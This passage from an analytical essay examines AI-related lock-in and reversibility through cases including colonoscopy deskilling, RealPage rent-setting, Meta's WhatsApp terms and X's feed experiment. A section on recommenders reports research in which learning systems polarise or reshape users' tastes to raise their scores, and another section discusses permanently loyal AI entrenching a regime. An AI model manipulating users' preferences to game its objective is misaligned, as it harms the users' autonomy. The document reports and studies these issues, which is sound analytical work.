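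Switching may also be expensive because of rules that people made. Puffert describes how Britain's undersized coal wagons survived until the middle of the 20th century, partly because the law on wagon ownership made it expensive for railways to scrap them. The wagons soon disappeared once their ownership changed. Before accepting that a remedy costs too much, an assessor should ask whether someone could change the rules that make it expensive.

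Some lock-in is welcome. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most keep to one side, everyone does, and nobody wants that to be easy to change. Similarly, hospitals can build on a common format for medical records only if they expect it to last.

Constitutions are deliberately hard to change. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which protects people's rights from a passing majority. The same document barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808. An assessor who scored only the difficulty of reversal would miss that it was a benefit in the first case and a grave harm in the second.

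### The Collingridge dilemma

In Arthur's example with the better but slower technology, the owner of B can tip the market with 63 points if she acts before anyone has adopted A. If she waits until 100 people have adopted A, she needs about 435 points. But the case for acting early depends on knowing that B gains 0.3 with each adoption, and people may not find that out until they have used B for a while.

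David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because companies deploy systems continuously in high-stakes sectors, where people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant damage.

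The dilemma is common but not inevitable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds several ways regulators escaped it. For example, a new engine may burn a familiar fuel, so regulators can predict its fumes without understanding the engine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not calculate every way a system might fail, but they built in layers of protection from the start. Regulators did worse where the risk depended on how people and institutions would respond, or where the technology was a loosely defined capability with many uses. An AI system that changes the habits of the people around it looks much more like these hard cases than like a new engine.

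Even when regulation succeeded, it often came late. Millions of dirty cars were already on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts catching up later as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. Lock-in makes that condition harder to meet, because repair becomes more expensive while regulators are still learning.

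Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse, and making decisions that are easy to correct. He preferred many small units to a few large ones because a mistake in a small unit leaves fewer people committed to it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests either making rules flexible enough to change as people learn or trying earlier to predict what a technology will do.

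Early regulation can also create lock-in. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that a first intervention can set a course that is hard for later regulation to correct, and recommends building revision and rollback into AI policy from the start. Suppose a regulator required every hospital to offer bookings by app, and hospitals bought software, retrained staff and closed their telephone booking lines. If the rule turned out to be a mistake, repealing it would not restore those lines.

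### Passive and actively maintained lock-in

Arthur assumed that anyone may adopt either of two technologies, A and B, and that nobody acts strategically to promote either one. In his model, the winning technology stays ahead because of what other people have already chosen. A persistent optimizer can instead hold a state in place by acting again whenever someone disturbs it.

Suppose the hospital reopens its telephone line and persuades 10,000 patients to use it again, at a cost of £10 each. If the lock-in was passive, this £100,000 may be enough to keep the line in use. The process that emptied the line then works in reverse, because with so many callers the hospital can justify a full team, which keeps waits short and helps to keep patients calling.

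Now suppose the booking system still scores better when patients use the app, and its reminders and default settings move half a per cent of the telephone patients back to the app each week, starting with 50 in the first week. Winning back 50 patients a week costs the hospital £500, or £26,000 a year, for as long as the system runs. If the hospital stops paying, the telephone patients will slowly return to the app, even though the system never detects the hospital's campaign and has no goal of defeating it.

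Actively maintained lock-in is sometimes easier to end than passive lock-in, because a hospital that controls the system can change its measure. Passive lock-in has no equivalent fix, because no one controls the choices that other people have already made. A hospital may face both at once. Even after an engineer changes the measure, patients may stay with the app because the telephone team is still too small.

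Lock-in is worst when an active process sustains it and nobody can switch that process off. In a 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by who has authority over the agents. An organisation that runs all the agents can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each gives up some of that control. In "open environments", persistent agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority, and many of the possible controls depend on collective action. If such agents kept steering people towards some state, many organisations would have to act together to stop them, which is the same difficulty that keeps passive lock-in in place.

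People and companies also maintain lock-in. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology is hard to control late largely because groups with an interest in it form around it and defend it. This kind of lock-in can weaken when employees resign, officials retire or voters change their minds. Some of the most serious worries about AI concern a future in which those in power no longer depend on employees, officials or voters.

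### Locking in the values of a whole society

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count value lock-in among the systemic risks of AI. They fear that AI could freeze today's moral and political views before people have time to improve on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives an example. A system designed in 2026 may take too little account of digital sentience, the possibility that software can have feelings. By 2050 people may recognise the omission, but find that such systems dominate government and are too entrenched to change.

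For this to happen, four things have to be true:

- The values that people build into AI systems leave out something important.
- Those systems come to make or enforce the decisions that matter.
- Nobody can later change or remove them.
- No society with different values is left to compete with this one or set it an example.

The premise about missing values is easy to accept, since every earlier generation has held some moral views that later ones rejected. This does not mean that all value lock-in is bad, since few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery. Lock-in is harmful when it prevents people from correcting values that turn out to be wrong, and nobody can be sure in advance which those are.

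The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can change the systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* asserts this entrenchment in its example but does not establish it. AI developers now replace their models every few months, so permanent values would have to come from the institutions around the software, or from people with the power to keep the software as it is.

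*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how AI could help a regime stay in power indefinitely. A regime can never be certain that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it might be able to make AI supporters permanently loyal. Using them to stay in power would be actively maintained lock-in on the scale of a state. AI could also search vast amounts of data for dissenters and let governments make binding commitments that last indefinitely. If a single government came to rule the world, no rival state would be left to put pressure on it. No historical case tests these arguments, because every past regime has depended on human supporters.

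Other writers expect people to lose control by gradual drift, without any regime planning it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). His main objection is that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. He argues that people in these scenarios hardly react, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites did so when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, as did American screenwriters more recently when they went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

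The disagreement resembles the difference between Arthur's two kinds of technology. In the drift scenarios, each step towards dependence on AI makes the next one easier. Jedlička expects growth to create its own obstacles, much as it does with the dam sites, because as AI displaces more people, more of them have a reason to oppose it. But this opposition also has to be strong enough, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also accepts lock-in as a mechanism, and expects early technical and political choices to have lasting effects on later systems.

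His critique is therefore strongest against the idea that the whole world could drift into one fixed set of values without a struggle. It applies less to a government that tries to entrench itself, because surveillance and permanently loyal AI would weaken the resistance his argument depends on.

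## Infrastructure, lost skills and market positions

Changes in buildings, professional skills and markets have followed the spread of AI. The evidence on these smaller changes is better than the evidence on frozen values, since nobody can yet observe a society whose values AI has locked in. How hard the changes are to undo depends on who can act, how quickly they can do so, and whether the change came from an AI system or from the firm behind it. If it came from a decision by the firm, replacing the software won't stop the firm from making the same decision again.

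### Data centres and leases

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), citing a Bloomberg count. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

A 30-year lease is not lock-in on its own, because the cost of leaving falls every year, whereas under lock-in it rises. Suppose a company leases a data centre for $100 million a year and has no right to leave early. After five years it still owes $2.5 billion, and after twenty it owes $1 billion. If the company finds another tenant who pays $60 million a year for the last 25 years, leaving after year five costs $1 billion.

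Lock-in begins when others invest because of a data centre or come to depend on it. An electricity company builds a gas power station to supply it, the town council comes to rely on its taxes, and a second data centre opens nearby because the power lines are already there. Closing the first one would then hurt people who weren't party to its lease, and each addition gives more of them a reason to oppose closure. A crew could demolish the building in months, but the power station may have decades of use left, and nobody can cheaply recover the carbon dioxide it has already emitted.

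Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, quote a McKinsey estimate that data centres worldwide could need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, against about 60 in 2023. They are more concerned with what they call systemic risks, which arise more from AI's integration into the economy than from its direct use of electricity and water. They consider the resulting harms potentially irreversible but acknowledge that the size of the risks is uncertain. Their evidence is a literature review and six interviews, which they treat as illustrations. This evidence is a reason to ask about irreversibility before building a data centre, but it does not show that any particular data centre does irreversible damage. They recommend assessing systemic risks before any major expansion of infrastructure, when changing plans also costs least.

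Executives, not AI systems, signed these leases because they expected demand for AI, and much of what they are paying for could run other software. The companies, their landlords and the governments that grant planning permission can end the leases or close the power stations, but switching off a model would not do either.

### Depending on a model provider

A firm can also come to depend on the company that supplies its AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) considers firms that stop buying software and use coding agents to write their own. Such a firm owns its code and no longer depends on its old software vendor, but it now relies on the company that provides the agent. That reliance continues after the program is finished, because running, maintaining, extending and eventually retiring a program commonly account for 60 to 80 per cent of its lifetime cost.

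Suppose the hospital writes its own booking software with an agent, and the provider then triples its price. The software keeps running, because the hospital owns it. If a competitor's agent can work on the same code, the hospital may be able to change provider within days. Switching will take longer if staff rely on the provider's own tools for permissions, monitoring and stored notes, because they will have to rebuild those elsewhere. Doing without agents altogether would take longest, because the hospital would have to recruit programmers, who would have to learn a large program that no person wrote. Dependence on AI in general may therefore be much harder to undo than dependence on one provider.

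Klotz's argument is conceptual, and he thinks it is too early for large-scale evidence. He does cite an analysis of more than 129,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which found that 16 to 23 per cent had adopted coding agents within months of their release. Such quick adoption is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop using them.

Some of this dependence comes from the technology, because a hospital that finds an agent useful will build its work around it. The rest comes from the provider's decisions about what to charge and whether customers can take their settings and records when they leave.

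### Habits that settle among agents

When agents from many organisations deal with one another, they can settle into habits that nobody chose. Suppose 200 clinics use agents to send referrals to a hospital, and each agent keeps notes on what has worked. In a busy week the hospital's agent falls behind, and a few clinics' agents resend their referrals. Those get answered sooner, so the agents note this and begin sending every referral twice. Other agents pick up the practice, and the hospital's agent soon treats any referral that arrives only once as low priority. If a clinic's agent then stops sending duplicates, that clinic's patients will wait longer.

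An engineer can edit one agent's notes in minutes. The clinics could end the habit only if all 200 did this at about the same time. The hospital could end it alone, because every referral passes through its agent and the hospital can change how that agent sets priorities. But in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, there may be nobody in the hospital's position.

The AI systems themselves contributed more to this change than to any other change to infrastructure. The firms decided to let their agents keep notes and act on them, but none of them chose the habit that resulted. The habit might also disappear without anyone trying to end it, if the clinics' suppliers replaced the underlying models or cleared the notes.

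### Endoscopists who used AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera to look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

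*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen, and it switched on automatically on randomly scheduled days. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool arrived and three months after. The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

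Before the tool arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. This is a drop of six patients in every hundred, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The random schedule makes the study look stronger than it is. The schedule determined which patients had AI-assisted examinations after the tool arrived, but the main comparison is between the periods before and after its arrival, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics with more capacity for other patients. The clinics did 1,382 of the study's examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues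 acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether doctors examined patients more quickly when the clinics were busier.

The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. On those days, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below their rate of 28.4 per cent before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with unaided doctors whose performance AI had already lowered. But if the clinics were rushed, detection would have fallen on every day, with or without AI. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

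The effect on patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and treats this one as an early signal.

### Would practice repair the loss?

Even if AI caused the drop, the Polish study cannot show that the drop was permanent, because the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. To find out whether their performance recovered, researchers would have had to take the tool away and keep measuring.

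In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in all, and the researchers counted those in which at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more was found.

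| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The researchers adjusted for differences between patients where needed and found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. They suggest the effect seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI.

The trial does not establish this, though it is a reasonable guess. Pedersen and colleagues did not measure how the doctors performed without AI while they were still using it on other patients, so the Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any. The trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the drop in Poland.

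Other details suggest that the effect is temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor can regain focus much sooner than relearn what an adenoma looks like, and doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have forgotten that within a few months. If there was a loss at all, the evidence on balance suggests that doctors could reverse it. We would learn much more from a trial that measured unaided performance before, during and at several points after the use of AI.

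Having doctors regularly work without AI may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The Polish clinics already did this, and the lower detection rates come from the days when doctors worked without it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

When a doctor regains a lost skill, that does not undo the harm to patients in the meantime. If a doctor misses an adenoma in March and regains full skill by September, the patient may still develop cancer before the next examination. An assessor should therefore record the doctor's loss of skill and the harm to the patient separately.

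Any loss of skill among doctors using the Polish software was a side effect, because the software had no objective that such a loss would serve. The hospital decides when its doctors use the software and whether anyone tracks how they perform without it, and it can change both without the manufacturer's help.

### When nobody learns the skill

Practice can restore a skill only in people who once had it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the routine work that beginners used to learn from. The firms still have experts for now, but nobody is gaining the experience to replace them.

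The delay makes this harder to reverse. Suppose the hospital needs 20 experienced endoscopists, a trainee takes four years to become one, and each specialist can supervise one trainee at a time. If the hospital restarts training when it has ten specialists left, it can be back to 20 in four years. If it waits until five are left, it needs eight years, even if nobody else retires. If it waits until all of them have gone, it must bring in teachers from elsewhere, and other hospitals may have none left either.

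Catalini and colleagues offer an economic model but no evidence that this has happened to a profession. Colonoscopy studies so far give the idea little support. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did no worse after AI than before. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures, though it compared only six endoscopists. But these trainees were still doing colonoscopies themselves, and the worry is about work that beginners no longer do at all.

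AI might also help a hospital that had neglected training rebuild its staff faster than the example suggests. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to speed up learning. In either case, the important decision is whether to hire beginners, which remains up to employers even when software can do a beginner's work.

### How pricing and recommendation systems entrench a firm

Suppose a landlord owns five flats in a district and charges $1,000 a month for each. If she alone raises the rent to $1,100, two tenants leave for cheaper flats nearby and her income falls from $5,000 to $3,300. Now suppose a pricing program sets rents for most flats in the district and raises them together. Her tenants have hardly anywhere cheaper to go, so they stay, and she collects $5,500.

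Every landlord who signs up makes the program more valuable to the others, because fewer cheap flats remain outside it. A competing program with few clients cannot offer this advantage, even if its forecasts are better. The firm that sells the leading program becomes hard to displace, and tenants pay higher rents. If the landlords have in effect agreed not to compete, the arrangement can also break antitrust law.

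A recommendation system can entrench a firm. An online shop with more customers has more records of what people buy, so it can make better suggestions, which attract more customers. Sellers then go where the customers are. A newcomer with a better algorithm still lacks the records. To undo this, a regulator might order the shop to let customers take their purchase histories to a competitor, but the newcomer would still have to attract sellers. Shoppers benefit from good recommendations, so an assessor needs to compare that benefit with what they lose if the shop later raises its fees because nobody can leave.

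### The rent-setting case

When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an algorithm might have raised rents across the United States, the lawsuits about it had just begun. In late 2022 and early 2023, class actions accused RealPage, a Texas software company, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of using its software to collude on rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee has now approved settlements with the renters, according to a filing of 15 October 2026.

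The settlement fund holds $359,925,000, according to its official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented a home in a property licensed for RealPage's pricing software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing and the court did not decide who was right, so the settlements do not prove that the software raised rents.

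Government cases have continued separately. RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that the settlement made the states' claims moot. The states asked a North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords have also settled with states. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

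If the renters' allegations are true, part of the harm is easy to reverse in principle, because a refund can repay an overcharge. Whether this fund does so depends on how much tenants overpaid and how many of them claim. Before any costs, an equal split would give each person about $360 if a million people claimed, or $36 if ten million did. A family that moved away because it could not afford the rent would get money, but not its old home or the children's places at the local school. The settlement is also hard to reopen, because the court dismissed the claims against these defendants with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again.

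Changing the software does not by itself bring rents down. A landlord who sets next year's rent by adding 3 per cent to this year's carries any earlier overcharge forward, with or without an algorithm. Rents would fall only if landlords began to compete for tenants again, which could take several rounds of leases. The legal remedy has also been slow. A tenant who overpaid in late 2018 would have waited about eight years for the settlement.

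The complaint is mainly about firms. Tenants could have made much the same accusation if the landlords had sent their figures to a human consultant who told each of them what to charge. The software could make such an arrangement cheaper to run across thousands of buildings, which may explain how it grew so large. But removing the algorithm would not help if the landlords kept sharing information another way.

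### WhatsApp and irreparable harm

Courts and regulators usually intervene in a market only after a long investigation, but they sometimes have the power to act sooner. A recent dispute over AI assistants shows how they decide that a harm is urgent enough to act on before the investigation ends.

On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. The terms barred other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants through WhatsApp's business interface, which left Meta AI as the only one available in the app. In November the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened an existing investigation of Meta to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered the company to suspend them. The authority reasoned that Meta's conduct might do "serious and irreparable harm to competition" before the investigation was over.

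The European Union followed in June 2026. Meta had let competitors back in for a fee in March, but the Commission concluded that the fee amounted to a ban in practice. It ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press, 2026).

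The Commission may issue such an order only if it finds an infringement of competition law "at first sight" and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. A risk of irreparable harm is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The Commission has used this power only once before under the current regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

Meta could reverse its policy in days, but the effects could last much longer. Suppose a small company reaches most of its users through WhatsApp. If it loses them for two years, it may run out of money and dismiss its engineers. A ruling in its favour in the third year would restore its access, but by then the company might no longer exist, and its former users might be used to Meta AI. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, described the harm as "almost impossible to repair". The legal term is "irreparable",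 but the harm is irreversible only in practice, since in principle someone could fund a new competitor and win the users back.

Meta disputes that competitors need WhatsApp. It told ANSA (2025), the Italian news agency, that WhatsApp is not an app store and that AI companies have other ways to reach customers. It also said that chatbots strained systems built for other uses, and called the European order a subsidy for some of the world's largest companies. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about necessity, technical strain and the replacement fee, and Meta said it would appeal.

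Meta's argument about other channels is more convincing for some competitors than for others. OpenAI already had a huge audience and would hardly disappear without WhatsApp, but a new company might. The Commission emphasised smaller companies and new entrants, but irreparable harm is still a prediction. If the order works and competitors survive, nobody can observe whether they would have failed without it.

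Meta, not Meta AI, wrote the new terms, and it could have favoured a weather service or a shop in the same way. The AI matters because its market is young and changing quickly, so regulators feared that a final decision would come too late. Ribera hopes to decide the main case before the three years run out, though that is still a long time in such a market.

### Agents that make it cheaper to leave

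There is a good argument that AI will weaken lock-in. Much of the expense of leaving a supplier comes from tedious work, such as copying records into a new format, reconnecting other programs and testing that everything still works. Agents can now do much of it.

Suppose the hospital considers replacing a vendor's booking system with a better one. The new system would save £150,000 a year, or £750,000 over a five-year contract. Moving would cost £900,000, made up of £200,000 for transferring data, £400,000 for reconnecting other systems and £300,000 for retraining staff, so the hospital stays. If coding agents cut the cost of transferring data and reconnecting systems by 80 per cent, moving costs only £420,000 and the hospital leaves. To keep it, the old vendor would have to cut its price by about £66,000 a year. Patients could therefore benefit from cheaper switching even if the hospital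 never switched. An assessor who relies on a cost estimate from before coding agents may greatly exaggerate how locked in the hospital is.

Agents can also use several platforms. A person may stick to one shopping app because checking five is a nuisance, but an agent can check all five and buy from the cheapest. This weakens the advantage of size. In Arthur's example, technology A wins permanently once it leads B by more than 20 adopters. If agents gave adopters of each technology four-fifths of the benefit of the other's users, A would need a lead of more than 100. On average, one technology would gain a decisive lead after about 10,200 adopters instead of 441.

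Some lock-in exists because many people would have to switch together, and agents may help there too. A clinic's agent could promise to adopt a new referral format if at least 150 of the other 199 clinics do the same, and collect similar promises from the other clinics' agents in an afternoon. Reopening the hospital's telephone line might need no coordination at all if an agent answered the calls. The agent would cost little when few people call, so the hospital could reopen the line for a handful of patients and expand it as more people call.

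Klotz reports that an index of software shares fell by about 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, as investors expected firms to use AI to build their own programs. He thinks this fear is exaggerated for most kinds of business software. He argues that building in-house makes most sense for simple utilities and for programs that set a firm apart from its competitors, and he expects firms to mostly keep buying regulated and critical systems. A hospital's patient records system is probably one of these, because a failed migration could hurt patients.

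Vendors can also use AI, and Klotz expects them to tailor their products more closely to each customer and tie them further into the customer's daily work, which makes leaving harder. A hospital that uses an AI agent to help it leave a vendor may then find the agent hard to replace, if the agent has accumulated years of notes on how the hospital works and the agent's provider won't release them.

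Agents can lower switching costs only where platforms give them access. A patient's agent cannot compare two booking services if one blocks it, and a shopper's agent cannot move a purchase history that the shop refuses to export. Meta's policy shows that a platform owner may have the means and motive to block other companies' assistants. Whether agents reduce lock-in in such markets will depend partly on the final decision in the WhatsApp case and on whether regulators require other platforms to admit agents that work for their users.

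## Altered preferences and beliefs

Making it easier to switch helps only people who want to switch. Suppose Maya has used a video app for two years, and a new law lets her move her viewing history to any competitor in a minute. She stays because the app shows her exactly what she likes. But she used to like something else, and the app's recommendations may be part of the reason her tastes changed. If so, she stays only because she wants to, and it is hard to say whether she has been harmed, let alone whether anyone could reverse the harm.

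### How a recommender can score higher by changing its users

Suppose the app recommends ten clips in January and ten in February, and scores a point for each clip Maya finishes. In January she would finish six of ten nature documentaries but only four of ten political rants. Showing her documentaries in both months therefore scores 12. Now suppose a month of rants gives her a taste for them, so that in February she would finish nine of ten. Showing her rants in both months then scores 4 + 9, or 13.

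A system that maximises each month's score separately shows documentaries in January. One that maximises the total for both months shows rants, losing two views in January to gain three in February, much as the hospital's booking system gave up some kept appointments in its first week to gain more later. It can learn to show Maya rants without a description of her taste, as long as a month of rants followed by more rants scored better across many viewers in training.

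The gain depends on how likely the taste is to develop. Suppose it develops with probability *p*, and the app otherwise returns to documentaries in February. Over two months, the expected total from starting with rants is 4 + 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 10 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 12 from documentaries only if *p* is above two-thirds. Over twelve months, the totals are 70 + 33*p* and 72, so a *p* of about 6 per cent is enough.

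Researchers described this incentive well before there was good evidence of its effects on real people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) pointed out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that prediction becomes easier. The paper also showed that a short-sighted objective does not reliably prevent learners from acting on this incentive. In the simplest tests, learners trained in the ordinary way ignored it. Many exploited it once the researchers added an outer training process that regularly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, because that process selected for results over a longer period.

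Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explained why engineers cannot remove a system's incentive to change users' opinions simply by withholding data about those opinions. The system already receives only click data, but today's recommendations still affect users' opinions, which in turn affect what they click tomorrow. In the paper's simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users early on, so that its later political recommendations would succeed more often.

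Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggested that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them strongly watch more. They also proposed that designers predict how a recommender would change its users before releasing it, and penalise changes that look suspicious.

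All this evidence came from simulated users who changed according to rules the researchers wrote. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-sighted recommender would act on the incentive. Such simulations establish that an optimiser can exploit changeable users who follow those rules, but not how real people behave. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of this influence occurs in practice. Later experiments have measured how far feeds and chatbots change real people, but such measurements do not show whether a system changes them in order to raise its score.

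### Switching X's feed on and off

The best field evidence on feeds comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In July 2023, the researchers recruited active American users and randomly assigned each to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Participants kept to their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

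| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to algorithmic | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

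Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The experiment did not directly test whether switching the algorithmic feed off undoes the effect of switching it on, because no participant did both. The result for switching on comes from 1,206 people who were using the chronological feed beforehand, and the result for switching off comes from 3,759 others who were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. People in the smaller group were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the contrast between the two results remained,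 but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. A direct test would put the same people through both changes and keep measuring for months afterwards.

However, the contrast has a plausible explanation. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user cancels it. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of participants who let them record their feeds at the end of the study. These feeds held 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for people they had moved to the algorithm than for people who had stayed off it. Turning the algorithm off would leave those posts in place, a simple form of hysteresis.

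This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off during the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised. If a change lasts because of the accounts people follow, it makes sense that quitting would have more effect than changing the order of posts.

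Anyone on X can unfollow an account in seconds, so the change is far from strictly irreversible. Participants may have kept these accounts because they liked them. The results also don't show that the algorithm shifted opinions because doing so raised its score. Engagement rose when people switched to the algorithm, but it also promoted entertainment and posts that were already popular. The political shift could have been a side effect, and could also reflect choices by the platform's owner.

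### How much of a chatbot's influence lasts

Researchers have measured how much of the change in people's opinions survives after they talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Averaged across conditions, their opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group.

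The researchers contacted participants again one month after the first experiment. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and in another set 42 per cent remained. At those rates, a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points after a month.

Most of the change, then, disappeared without anyone trying to reverse it. It is unclear how long the rest would last, because a single follow-up is not enough to establish the shape of the decline. If the effect kept fading at the same monthly rate, 5 to 7 per cent of it would remain after three months. But if the rest reflected arguments that people had come to accept as their own, it could last for years.

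Views about candidates seem to move less than views about policies. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 American adults talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that research, support rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the increase remained a month later.

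Newer systems are probably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive. But a larger immediate effect doesn't necessarily fade more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people outside a survey may not sit through long political discussions with a chatbot.

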